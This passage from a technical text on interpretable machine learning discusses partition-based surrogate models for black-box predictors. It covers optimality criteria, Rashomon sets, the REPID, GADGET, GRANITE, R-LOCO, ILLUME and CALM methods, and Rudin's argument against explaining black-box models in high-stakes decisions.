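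Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that fidelity, complexity and coverage can each act as a limit or as a penalty, depending on what the user needs. The analyst doesn't have to commit to one rule beforehand, and can instead fit surrogates with different numbers of regions and plot their error on new queries to see where adding regions stops reducing that error.

### What people can read

Researchers have not agreed on how many regions people can understand. Vidal and Ferry note that "interpretable model" has no universal definition, though researchers generally accept trees and rules as comprehensible when they have few parameters. Researchers usually measure a tree's size by its depth and number of leaves because an algorithm can count them.

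Psychological research suggests that how hard an explanation is to understand depends on more than its length. Yuan and colleagues cite Lage and others, who distinguish three kinds of complexity: the size of the explanation, the number of "cognitive chunks", and how often terms repeat. Two trees with eight leaves each can therefore differ in difficulty if one splits on two features and the other on seven.

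Layout also matters, and the best layout seems to depend on the task. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and lists of rules in an experiment, and people performed best with tables. Yuan and colleagues also cite a study in which trees worked better than tables for following conditional logic, and another in which structured text worked better than both when people had to find the conditions for a given action. In another experiment, aligning the conditions on the same feature made people much faster but hardly affected their accuracy. These findings help a designer present a given set of rules, but they don't set a maximum for $K$.

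Yuan and colleagues tested their own display, a tree that puts all conditions on the same feature in one column. In a usability study, 24 volunteers used it to perform non-trivial tasks with very high accuracy. The researchers also observed seven domain experts exploring financial data with the full system. The results suggest that a good display can make a larger set of rules manageable. They are weaker evidence that users understand the whole model, since people can answer set questions accurately without doing so.

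The right limit also depends on what the reader is trying to do. A loan officer explaining one decision follows a single path to one local formula. In a balanced tree, that path takes three questions with 8 leaves and six with 64. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats everyone has to read all 64 formulas in the larger tree, and comparing every pair of regions would take 2,016 comparisons instead of 28. The exact breast cancer tree has 2,279 leaves but can classify any patient in about a dozen questions. It could explain one patient's classification at a time, but nobody could use it to get an overview of the forest.

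## What does it mean to call a partition optimal?

"Optimal" means only that no alternative does better, so the analyst has to say what the alternatives are and how to compare them. For a surrogate, this means specifying the kind of region, the kind of local model, the loss, the weighting distribution, the number of regions (or a penalty for each one), and the sample of queries. Different criteria can give different optimal trees. For the breast cancer forest, the search that minimised depth and the search that minimised the number of leaves found different exact copies, each optimal by its own criterion.

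Changing any of the six can change the winner. Take $f(x) = |x|$ with $x$ spread uniformly from $-1$ to $1$, and a surrogate with two constant pieces, each an interval of $x$. A cut at a positive point $c$ lowers the mean squared error by

$$\frac{c^2(1-c)}{4(1+c)},$$

which is largest when $c^2 + c - 1 = 0$, at $c \approx 0.618$. By symmetry, a cut at $-0.618$ is equally good. Each row of the table changes one choice and keeps the other five.

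| Change | Best cut or cuts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.618 or −0.618 |
| Regions are intervals of the output | where $\lvert x\rvert = 0.5$ |
| Lines instead of constants | 0 |
| Largest error instead of squared error | every cut ties |
| Only positive inputs occur | 0.5 |
| Three regions instead of two | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| A random sample instead of all inputs | near 0.618 or near −0.618, depending on the sample |

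A cut at 0 is the best one when each piece is fitted with a line, but it doesn't reduce the error when each piece is fitted with a constant. If the fit is measured by its largest error, no cut helps with constants, because one piece always includes everything from 0 to one end of the interval. The outputs on that piece range from 0 to 1, so even the best constant has a largest error of 0.5.

Published claims of optimality often cover a narrower class of partitions than a reader might assume. OSRT's trees are the best among trees built from a prepared list of yes-or-no questions, and the map zones of Shikuri and Fujisawa are the best among combinations of 30 ready-made groups.

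### Proofs, gaps and local optima

Proving that a partition is optimal requires accounting for every alternative. Dynamic programming compares them all by using stored results, and tree search uses lower bounds to rule out those it doesn't examine.

A solver that stops early can still report a limit on how much the loss could be reduced. Suppose a solver is dividing the values 1 to 6 into three constant pieces. It has found {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, with a squared error of 2.5, and has proved that no division has an error below 1. Solvers usually give the gap as a share of the current loss, which here is 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent. The best division has an error of 1.5, so the possible improvement is smaller than the gap. A solver may also report a large gap when it has found the best solution but hasn't finished proving that it is the best. This could be the case for the 33 per cent gap reported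 for RS-ORT's tree on household electricity data.

The division {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} is also a local optimum. Moving either cut by one position leaves the error at 2.5 or raises it to 5, so a method that makes only such small changes would stop there. K-means can stop at a local optimum in the same way. Finding a local optimum doesn't show how much better the best division is. A greedy tree may not even be a local optimum, because the algorithm never adjusts earlier thresholds.

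Some methods mix exact and heuristic search. Vidal and Ferry describe one that optimises the upper levels of a tree exactly and cuts greedily near the leaves, and another that starts from a heuristic tree and improves parts of it with an exact solver. Solving parts of a tree exactly doesn't prove that the whole tree is optimal.

### From the sample to all inputs

A proof of optimality on a sample concerns only the inputs in that sample. To extend it to the weighting distribution, the analyst needs uniform convergence. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample loss is close to the expected loss for every surrogate in the class $\mathcal{G}$ at once:

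$$\big|\hat{R}(f,g) - R(f,g)\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

Let $\hat{g}$ be the best surrogate on the sample and $g^*$ the best for the whole distribution. Then

$$R(f,\hat{g}) \le \hat{R}(f,\hat{g}) + \epsilon \le \hat{R}(f,g^*) + \epsilon \le R(f,g^*) + 2\epsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat{g}$ has the lowest loss on the sample. A guarantee for one surrogate chosen in advance would not be enough, because the search tends to select surrogates whose loss happens to be low on this particular sample.

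Richer classes contain more surrogates that could look good by chance, so they need more queries. For four constant pieces along one ordering, the bound used for PLLI gave 29,000 queries. With the same tolerance and grid of 101 values, the bound gives the following query counts for trees on ten features.

| Class of surrogates | Sufficient number of queries |
|---|---|
| Four constant leaves, each cut on one feature | 36,000 |
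| Eight constant leaves, each cut on one feature | 76,000 |
| Four constant leaves, each cut a weighted sum of all ten features | 141,000 |

Each additional adjustable number multiplies the count of surrogates by 101 but adds only about 3,700 queries, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count.

If a region can be any set of inputs, no number of queries guarantees a good result. Suppose $f$ accepts half of all applicants. One region could contain exactly the accepted applicants in the sample, and the other everyone else. A surrogate that accepts everyone in the first region and rejects everyone in the second makes no mistakes on the sample, but it rejects every new applicant and so disagrees with $f$ on half of them.

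This example has no label noise, because $f$ supplies every label. The error comes from inputs that the sample leaves out. A region with 1 per cent of all inputs has a 37 per cent chance of receiving none of 100 queries, and the best partition of that sample is then chosen without any data on $f$ in that region. More queries reduce this error, but halving the bound on it takes four times as many.

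Even unlimited queries to $f$, at any inputs the analyst chooses, don't remove every sampling error, because they don't show how common each input is. If the bank has records of only 1,000 applicants, the analyst can fit a density to them and draw a million synthetic inputs. A partition chosen using those inputs will be close to the best one for the fitted density, but it may not be the best one for the bank's future applicants.

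### Ties and near-ties

An optimum doesn't have to be unique, even on a fixed sample. Suppose the outputs along one feature are 1 to 7, and the surrogate has three constant pieces. Groups of two, two and three values have a total squared error of $0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3$, as do groups of two, three and two, and groups of three, two and two. The cuts come after 2 and 4, after 2 and 5, or after 3 and 5, so no cut appears in all three solutions. Dynamic programming returns one of them, depending on how the program breaks ties. If the last output were 7.1 instead of 7, the first solution would no longer be optimal, but the other two would still tie.

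Three more groupings have an error of 4, so an analyst who accepts any error up to a third above the minimum can choose among six of the 15 possible groupings. A set of near-optimal models like this is called a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, list these sets for decision trees with yes-or-no features. For classification, their algorithm, SORTD, gives each tree $T$ the cost

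$$C(T) = \text{share of points misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

If $T^*$ is the best tree within a depth limit, the Rashomon set contains every tree within that limit for which

$$C(T) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C(T^*).$$

SORTD first finds $T^*$ by dynamic programming, then lists the other trees in order of objective value, lowest first. For each possible cut, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. Suppose the two best subtrees have objective values of 0.10 and 0.40 on the left, and 0.10 and 0.32 on the right. The best combination has a value of 0.20. The next candidates are $0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42$ and $0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50$, so SORTD takes the first and keeps the second in a queue. It extends the lists only when it needs another subtree, and a user can stop it after 100 trees or a million. The earlier method for this task, TreeFARMS, needs $\varepsilon$ in advance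 and doesn't produce the trees in order.

Arslan and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 datasets, for sets of between ten and a million trees. SORTD was up to a hundred times faster. Even with a depth limit of five, it listed most sets in under ten seconds. A complete set may contain more than $10^{12}$ near-optimal trees, even with only ten features and a depth limit of four. There are fewer different partitions than trees, because trees that make the same cuts in a different order can have the same regions.

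SORTD also works with squared error, so it could list surrogates fitted to a model's numerical outputs. Arslan and colleagues compared it, on ordinary datasets, with spending one minute refitting trees to random samples of the data. Refitting with either CART or an exact solver found orders of magnitude fewer trees within 10 per cent of the optimum. So an analyst who checks a tree's stability by refitting it to new samples may see only a small fraction of the alternatives.

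A user who doesn't need the complete set can get most of it faster. Vidal and Ferry report that PRAXIS, a 2026 method, recovers more of the set than earlier approximations and is still orders of magnitude faster than listing the whole set.

### What a single cut means

It is risky to draw conclusions from a single cut when several trees have almost the same loss. The best tree may cut first on whether debt is below 40, while another that is nearly as good may cut first on income. An analyst can check for this by listing the 100 best trees. If 97 of them cut first on debt, at thresholds between 36 and 44, then the importance of debt hardly depends on which tree is chosen, but the exact threshold of 40 does.

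Arslan and colleagues tested how well a few trees represent the rest. They measured a feature's importance by how much the loss rises when the trees can't use it, and compared the results for the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. The best tree's five most important features closely matched those from the 10,000 trees on 19 of 29 datasets, and the best 100 trees' top five did so on 26. The full ranking of features was less reliable. The best tree's ranking agreed well with the ranking from the 10,000 trees on only 5 datasets, and the best 100 trees' ranking did so on 17.

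A cut can appear in every near-optimal tree without marking a change in the model. For example, the best approximation of $|x|$ by two constants switches between them at 0.618 or $-0.618$, but the slope of $|x|$ changes only at 0. The cut falls where switching constants reduces the loss most, and a different kind of local model would move it.

### Regions with fewer interactions

Some methods choose regions for a purpose other than fit. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, look for regions in which one chosen feature has the same effect on every case. REPID uses the same kind of curves as the method that grows a separate tree for each feature. The curve for case $i$ gives the output of $f$ at grid points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of the chosen feature. REPID subtracts the curve's own average to get a centred curve, $c_i$. If $\bar{c}_Z$ is the average centred curve in a region $Z$,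 the region's risk is

$$\mathcal{R}(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in Z} \big(c_i(z_k) - \bar{c}_Z(z_k)\big)^2.$$

REPID cuts on the other features, using greedy recursive splitting to lower the total risk.

The main theoretical result is that this risk depends only on interactions with the chosen feature. Any part of $f$ that depends on the chosen feature alone adds the same shape to every curve, so it cancels when the average curve is subtracted from each. Any part that doesn't involve the feature only moves a whole curve up or down, which centring removes. If the risk is zero, all the centred curves in the region are identical.

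The paper's example is the function with slopes of 16, 8, 0 and −8 from the 2023 comparison of tree algorithms. As in that comparison, the best first cut is on the yes-or-no feature, $x_3$, and cuts on $x_1$ remove the rest. VINE, an older method, clusters the curves first and then searches for rules that describe the clusters. When it started from five clusters on this example, some of its final groups still mixed curves of different shapes.

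Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio call their regional plots optimal, but a greedy search can miss regions that only a second level of cuts would reveal.

REPID's regions describe the effect of only one feature, so they don't form a surrogate. For $f(x) = x_1 + 100x_2$, all the centred curves for $x_1$ are the same straight line, so REPID makes no cut. Its plot describes the effect of $x_1$ perfectly but contains no information about $x_2$, which causes nearly all the variation in the output.

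REPID also produces different regions for each feature. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, generalise it to a method called GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features. GADGET grows its tree by recursive partitioning too, but adds up the risks for all the features in a chosen set $J$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j \in J} \mathcal{R}_j(Z_k).$$

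The risk can use REPID's centred curves, SHAP values, or accumulated local effects. The last adds up local changes in $f$ at realistic inputs, which avoids the impossible feature combinations that REPID's curves can include. The paper proves that, for all three, the objective minimises interactions between the chosen features and the others. It also introduces a permutation test to detect which features interact.

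GADGET's regions can form a surrogate if $J$ includes all the features. If the total risk for the centred curves is then zero, $f$ is additive in every region, and the sum of a region's average curves plus a constant equals $f$ exactly there. If some risk remains, the sum is still a usable surrogate, but GADGET doesn't directly optimize the regions for the surrogate's fidelity to $f$.

### Regions where explanations agree

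Two explanation methods can give the same feature different importance. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace this disagreement to two sources, which they illustrate with the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4.$$

Here $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is 1. A method that measures the effect of $x_1$ alone gives it a score of 0, because its positive and negative effects cancel, while a method that includes interactions gives it $3x_1x_2$. After a cut on $x_2$, both methods give $3x_1$ in one region and $-3x_1$ in the other. Methods can also give $x_4$ different scores, because some assign it part of the effect of $x_3$ and others don't. A cut on $x_3$ removes this difference.

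GRANITE takes two methods, which give feature $i$ the scores $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$, and calculates their disagreement in a region:

$$\mathcal{D}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_i(X) - \psi_i(X)\big) \,\Big|\, X \in Z\Big].$$

Both scores use only inputs from $Z$, and $\ell$ can be the squared or absolute difference. The best partition has the lowest sum of $\mathcal{D}(Z_k)$ over its regions. As printed, this sum gives every region equal weight, so a cut that leaves the disagreement unchanged on both sides would double the total. Weighting each region by its share of the inputs fixes this.

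To find the regions, GRANITE combines each feature's value from one data point with the remaining values from every other point, and queries $f$ at each combination. With 1,000 points and ten features, this takes about 10 million queries. GRANITE then grows a tree greedily, considering at most 40 cuts per feature by default, and prunes it using a penalty per leaf. REPID and GADGET are special cases of GRANITE's objective.

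Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how much disagreement remained on test data for boosted trees, as a percentage of the disagreement without cuts.

| Explanations compared | One level of cuts | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects with and without interactions | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Importance with and without interactions | 42 | 16 | 6 |
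| Effects with and without dependence between features | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Importance with and without dependence between features | 26 | 6 | 3 |

The results for a neural network and a random forest were similar, so the methods nearly agreed on this dataset with up to eight regions. Like other tree methods, GRANITE may need many regions when effects change smoothly. It can reduce the number by ignoring interactions between pairs of features and plotting each pair's joint effect instead.

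Whether GRANITE's regions make a good surrogate depends on which explanations it compares. Suppose the features are independent, $\ell$ is the squared difference, and one explanation includes interactions while the other leaves them out. The variance of each interaction then enters the disagreement once for every feature involved, but enters the squared error of the best additive surrogate only once. If $f$ has only pairwise interactions, the disagreement is twice that error, so the same partition minimises both. For the product $x_1x_2$, the disagreement is 2/9 and the error is 1/9.

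If the two methods differ only in how they treat dependence between features, the regions may be useless as a surrogate. When the features are independent, the methods agree everywhere, so GRANITE does not divide the inputs. For the product, this leaves a single region, where the best additive surrogate has an R-squared of 0.

### Regions with similar feature importance

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, group inputs for which the same features matter. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one predictor with all the features, $f_0$, and another without feature $j$, $f_{-j}$. Let $V$ measure how well a prediction matches the target $y$, for example as 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance. The importance of feature $j$ for one data point is

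$$\Delta_j(x,y) = V\big(f_0(x),y\big) - V\big(f_{-j}(x),y\big).$$

The goal is a partition in which this importance hardly varies within a region:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\Delta_j(X,Y) \mid X \in Z_k\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } k.$$

R-LOCO clusters data points by their lists of feature importance values, $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_p$, instead of by their features. The explanation for a point is the average importance of each feature in its cluster. A new input joins the cluster whose points have the smallest total distance from it. This rule favours small clusters, because the total grows with the number of points. For example, an input would join a cluster of 10 points at an average distance of 5 (a total of 50) instead of a closer cluster of 100 points at an average distance of 1 (a total of 100). Using the average distance would avoid this.

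Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on a function that equals $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is at most 0 and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. They left $x_6$ out of the evaluation and checked whether each method ranked the two active features highest. R-LOCO's selections were correct 97 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for LIME and 41 per cent for local Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. Picking two of the remaining five features at random would score 40 per cent. On a harder function with interactions and four true regions, R-LOCO scored 67 per cent. Given the true regions, it scored 94 per cent, so most of its errors came from the clustering.

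They also prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise-linear model, the importance values there don't depend on the formulas in other regions. They hid each method's highest-ranked features on two real datasets and measured how much the black-box model's performance fell. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On Californian house prices, it was best for the top three features, but a method that looks for agreement between explanations was slightly better for the rest.

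R-LOCO gives importance scores for its regions but no predictions, so the regions aren't a surrogate. An analyst could fit a local model in each region, but the regions may not suit such models. For the product $x_1x_2$, both importance values equal $x_1^2x_2^2$ up to a constant factor, so R-LOCO groups inputs by the size of the product and ignores its sign. Each group contains matching positive and negative outputs that cancel, and the best linear model in every group is 0. Amoukou and Brunel describe the same failure for a similar function and suggest adding signed differences between the predictions of $f_0$ and $f_{-j}$. For the product, these differences equal the output, so the extended method would group inputs by their output, much as PLLI does.

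## How far can the surrogate be trusted as an account of the model?

In region $Z_2$ of the loan surrogate, each extra point of debt adds 0.6 points of risk. A loan officer may conclude from this that the formula predicts the black-box model's output for such applicants, that the model itself uses debt, and that debt makes people with low incomes more likely to default. High fidelity is evidence only for the first conclusion, and only for inputs like those in the test sample.

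### Two features with the same values

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from the tax return ($x_2$), and the two figures match for every applicant in the data. The black-box model uses only the form, and its output is $f(x) = x_1$. Every surrogate of the form

$$g(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

reproduces $f$ exactly on the data, whatever the value of $a$. With $a = 0$, the surrogate uses only the tax return, which the model ignores. Trees have the same problem. Cutting either feature at 50 gives the same regions, so the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

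The analyst can determine $a$ with a single query outside the data, but not with more applicants from the same source. At $x_1 = 60$ and $x_2 = 40$, the surrogate gives $40 + 20a$ and the model gives 60, so $a$ must be 1. One query is enough only because the analyst is choosing among these particular surrogates. A model that took the larger of the two incomes would also give 60, and the analyst would need a second query with the values swapped to rule it out.

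Real features are seldom identical, but strongly correlated ones have nearly the same effect. If the two incomes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99, cutting $x_2$ at its mean removes 98 per cent as much squared error as cutting $x_1$ at its mean. Methods that search for interactions have this problem too. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* warns that its trees may cut on a feature that is merely correlated with the one that interacts, and that REPID has the same limitation.

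The choice of weighting distribution can prevent the mistake. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which breaks the link between the two incomes, so a surrogate that used the wrong income would fit badly. However, the surrogate must then also fit combinations of features that no applicant has. An analyst can instead fit the surrogate to realistic inputs, then use a few unrealistic queries to check which features matter.

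Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, provide more direct evidence that a surrogate with high fidelity can still give the wrong reasons for a model's outputs. They built artificial classifiers whose true feature importances they knew, then explained them with ILLUME, a method that fits a linear surrogate whose coefficients vary from input to input. With 8 features, the surrogate matched 80 per cent of the classifiers' outputs, and the cosine similarity between its importance scores and the true ones was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical proportions. With 16 features, it still matched 79 per cent of the outputs, but the similarity fell to 0.18. The scores from LIME and SHAP were further from the true ones in both cases.

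Someone can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature by choosing a surrogate that closely matches the model's predictions but uses correlated features instead.

A surrogate describes only the model, so it cannot by itself support the third conclusion, which is about the world. Even if the model predicts defaults well, debt may only be correlated with the real cause of default, such as illness. Paying off the debt would then lower the model's output without making the applicant more likely to repay the new loan.

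### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using separate explanations of black-box models for important decisions. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model behind it. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read instead.

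The exact copies of random forests fit the first part of this argument. The pulsar forest had an exact copy small enough to replace it, but the breast cancer forest did not, so any surrogate for the breast cancer forest that is short enough to read must be wrong for some inputs.

Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead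 of explanations.

An invented example shows how a linear surrogate can go wrong in this way. Suppose a model's score is the square of a person's number of previous convictions, so that 0, 1 and 2 convictions give scores of 0, 1 and 4. In the data, everyone in group A has either no convictions or two, and everyone in group B has one. The formula

$$g = 2 \times \text{convictions} - 1 \ \text{ (if in group B)}$$

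matches every score exactly. A reader would conclude that the model favours group B, although it ignores the group. A surrogate with a curve for convictions would fit equally well without mentioning the group, and the data give no reason to prefer one to the other. Again, one query would decide. For a member of group A with one conviction, the model gives 1 and the linear surrogate gives 2.

Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could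 find and correct problems in the data.

### Auditing a model from outside

One reply is that people often have to examine a model they can't replace. A journalist or regulator can't make a company give up its product, and Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret. Sometimes there may be no adequate replacement, since *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models can't adequately represent many real problems. It also cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

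These are good reasons to study black-box models, but they don't make a surrogate's features more reliable. ProPublica's analysis was an audit of this kind. It examined whether the model used race, which a surrogate's fidelity can't establish. A surrogate can help an auditor decide what to test. An auditor who can query the model can then change one feature for a few hundred people, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outputs change.

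An auditor who has only a file of past scores can't rerun the model with a different race entered, and no auditor can if race is not an input. In either case, the surrogate can show that two groups receive different scores after allowing for whatever its formula captures of their records. That difference may be serious in itself, but it doesn't show how the model produces the scores. Vidal and Ferry consider explanations particularly important where a transparent model is infeasible, but warn that explanations can be "misleading, unstable, or manipulable".

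### Measuring where the surrogate is wrong

A second reply is that the user can often find out which cases the surrogate gets wrong. Suppose the surrogate has four regions of equal size and agrees with the model in 99 per cent of cases in three of them and 63 per cent in the fourth. The overall agreement is 90 per cent, as in Rudin's example, but a user who sees the separate figures can rely on the surrogate in the first three regions and disregard it in the fourth. For a single applicant, the user can query the model and compare its output with the surrogate's.

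This answers Rudin's objection about wrong outputs, although an average can still hide failures inside a region. It doesn't answer the objection about wrong reasons, because the model and the surrogate can reject the same applicant for different reasons, such as high debt in the model and low income in the surrogate.

A surrogate's perfect agreement with the model does not guarantee that its explanations are right. When the surrogate's prediction for a case differs from the model's output, ILLUME looks for a similar case with the same model output where the two match, and uses that case's explanation instead. Every explanation then comes from a prediction that matches the model's, but the model may have given the two cases the same output for different reasons.

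An analyst can measure errors about features by testing the surrogate's coefficients as well as its outputs. For $Z_2$, the analyst could raise the debt of 200 applicants by one point each, query the model again, and check whether its outputs rise by about 0.6. The analyst could report the result next to the region's fidelity.

### Using the surrogate in place of the model

The third reply is that if the surrogate is accurate enough, the bank can use it to make the decisions. The surrogate then has no other model to misrepresent, and the features in its formula are the ones that determine the outcome. This follows Rudin's recommendation and uses the black box only to train the surrogate.

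Fidelity to the model doesn't show whether the surrogate is accurate enough, because accuracy is measured against the true labels. The four-region surrogate for Boston house prices had a mean squared error 22 per cent higher than the forest's, while the pruned copies of the small forests were almost exactly as accurate as the originals.

Readable models can mislead too. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons a person reads off such a model may include irrelevant conditions. Take the six-leaf tree that rejects applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: low income, high debt and a short time in the current job. It tests all three before rejecting an applicant with a low income, low debt and a new job. Low debt is on the path to that leaf but is irrelevant, because the tree would also reject the applicant if the debt were high. A program can quickly remove such conditions for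 trees, so the paper recommends computing explanations even for readable models.

### Predictors built from regions

Instead of fitting a surrogate and hoping that it is accurate, an analyst can build the predictor from regions from the start. The method that grows a separate tree for each feature, published in February 2026, does this. It calls its models CALMs, for conditionally additive local models. For a numerical target, a CALM predicts

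$$\hat{y}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j^{(r_j)}(x_j),$$

where $r_j$ is the region for feature $j$, which depends only on the other features. By default, each tree has at most two levels, so a feature has at most four curves.

XGBoost is the black box that helps choose the trees. The method then fits all the curves together to the original labels, in small steps. Each step adjusts one curve, using only the data in its region and the error that the other curves leave.

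The tests covered 24 datasets with 106 to 45,222 rows and 4 to 44 features. XGBoost was more accurate than CALM on 11 of the 14 regression datasets but on just 4 of the 10 classification datasets, counting only differences larger than the variation between test folds. The table gives some of the results, where error is the root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Dataset | Measure | Additive model | CALM | XGBoost |
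|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | accuracy | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Home-equity credit | accuracy | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Customer churn | accuracy | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| Phonemes | accuracy | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.900 |
| Bicycle rentals | error | 100.2 | 62.4 | 39.4 |
| California house prices | error | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Aerofoil noise | error | 4.54 | 3.05 | 1.54 |

Rudin's claim about accuracy holds for reoffending and credit, the kinds of decision that concern her most. In both cases, a plain additive model without regions did at least as well as XGBoost. For customer churn, adding a few regions closed almost all of the gap between the additive model and XGBoost. For bicycle rentals and aerofoil noise, replacing the black box with a CALM would greatly reduce accuracy. Where XGBoost beat the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37 per cent of the gap in regression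 and 31 per cent in classification. Trees with three levels raised these figures to 49 and 41 per cent but allow up to eight curves per feature. None of the methods had its settings tuned for each dataset, so a carefully tuned XGBoost might have a larger lead.

CALM's curves are the model's actual calculation, but people can still misread them. In the user test, participants answered 54 per cent of questions correctly with the curves and 34 per cent with heat maps. Participants all saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the difference.

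The regions also depend on the sample. Five fits, each to a different 80 per cent of the data, all agreed on whether to divide a feature's curve for 77 per cent of the features. They all agreed on the features used throughout a feature's tree for 71 per cent. Features with no tree in any fit count as agreement, so these figures overstate how stable the trees are. As with the near-optimal partitions, a condition in one CALM may be missing from another that predicts about as well.

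### Jumps at the borders

A partition can give two almost identical people very different explanations. In the loan surrogate, if an applicant's debt is 50 per cent of income, the predicted risk drops from about 40 per cent to 19.5 per cent when income reaches 50 thousand, and the coefficients change too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) lists this lack of smoothness among the drawbacks of decision trees.

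The jump may be real, since lenders do use thresholds and boosted trees consist of steps. But a surrogate also produces jumps where the model has none. For the product $x_1x_2$, the best first cut is at $x_1 = 0$. For two inputs with $x_2 = 1$ just either side of that cut, the surrogate gives $-0.5$ and $0.5$, while the model gives almost 0 for both. The explanation also reverses at the cut, from "$x_2$ lowers the output" to "$x_2$ raises it", although $x_2$ has almost no effect there. More regions make the jumps smaller, since with $m$ equal strips the coefficients of neighbouring strips differ by $2/m$.

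CALM also has jumps, and they can be harder to see because changing one feature may switch the curve for another. In the model of bicycle rentals, the curves for temperature and year change between 6 and 7 in the morning. Moving the hour across that border changes the prediction by the difference on the hour's own curve plus another 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features. CALM's plots mark such borders with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the jump. There is no border between 8 and 10 in the morning, so the reader can take the change directly from the curves, which show 353 fewer rentals on a working day and 134 more on a day off.

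ILLUME avoids borders by letting the coefficients change gradually. A neural network produces a matrix of weights, $W(x)$, for each input $x$. Multiplying the features by these weights gives a few new variables, $z = W(x)x$. One linear surrogate for the whole dataset then predicts the model's output from $z$. Combining the weights with the surrogate's coefficients gives one coefficient per original feature for that input.

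ILLUME penalises weights that change quickly with the input. With one feature, $z = w(x)\,x$, and the slope of $z$ is $w(x) + w'(x)\,x$. The second term would be zero if the weight were constant, so ILLUME penalises its square. Piaggesi and colleagues compared each case's explanation with the least similar explanation among those of its nearest neighbours in the same predicted class. On 18 real datasets, the average similarity was 0.959 with the penalty and 0.863 without it.

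Smoothness is not evidence that an explanation is right, because a method that gave every case the same explanation would score 1 for smoothness. LIME scored 0.978 on the smoothness test but only 0.230 on a second test, which checks whether cases with similar model outputs have similar explanations. ILLUME scored 0.656 on the second test. That test isn't conclusive either, since a model can give two cases the same output for different reasons.

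Coefficients that vary with the input also make it easier to match the model for the wrong reasons. Giving $x_2$ a coefficient of $x_1$, and $x_1$ a coefficient of 0, reproduces the product $x_1x_2$ exactly. Swapping the two variables works equally well, yet the first explanation credits only $x_2$ for every prediction and the second credits only $x_1$. ILLUME also lacks the main advantage of a partition, which is a short set of rules for the whole model. A neural network determines the formula for each input, so the reader gets a separate explanation for each prediction.

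### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these tests used tables with a modest number of named features, at most 44 for CALM. Piaggesi and colleagues designed ILLUME for features people can already understand. Their real datasets had at most 71 columns after they turned categories into yes-or-no features, and their black-box models for those datasets were all boosted trees.

Images and text don't come with features of this kind. A cut on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a reader, so the analyst must first construct features, such as whether a segment of the picture is visible or whether a word is present. For images, the surrogate then describes how the classifier responds to pictures with pieces missing, which may never occur in use. Results on tabular data therefore don't show how well region-based surrogates would explain an image classifier or a language model.

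Rudin gives the example of an image classifier applied to a photograph of a dog. The map of the areas that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which areas the network used as evidence, but they don't explain why it would label the photograph a husky rather than a flute.
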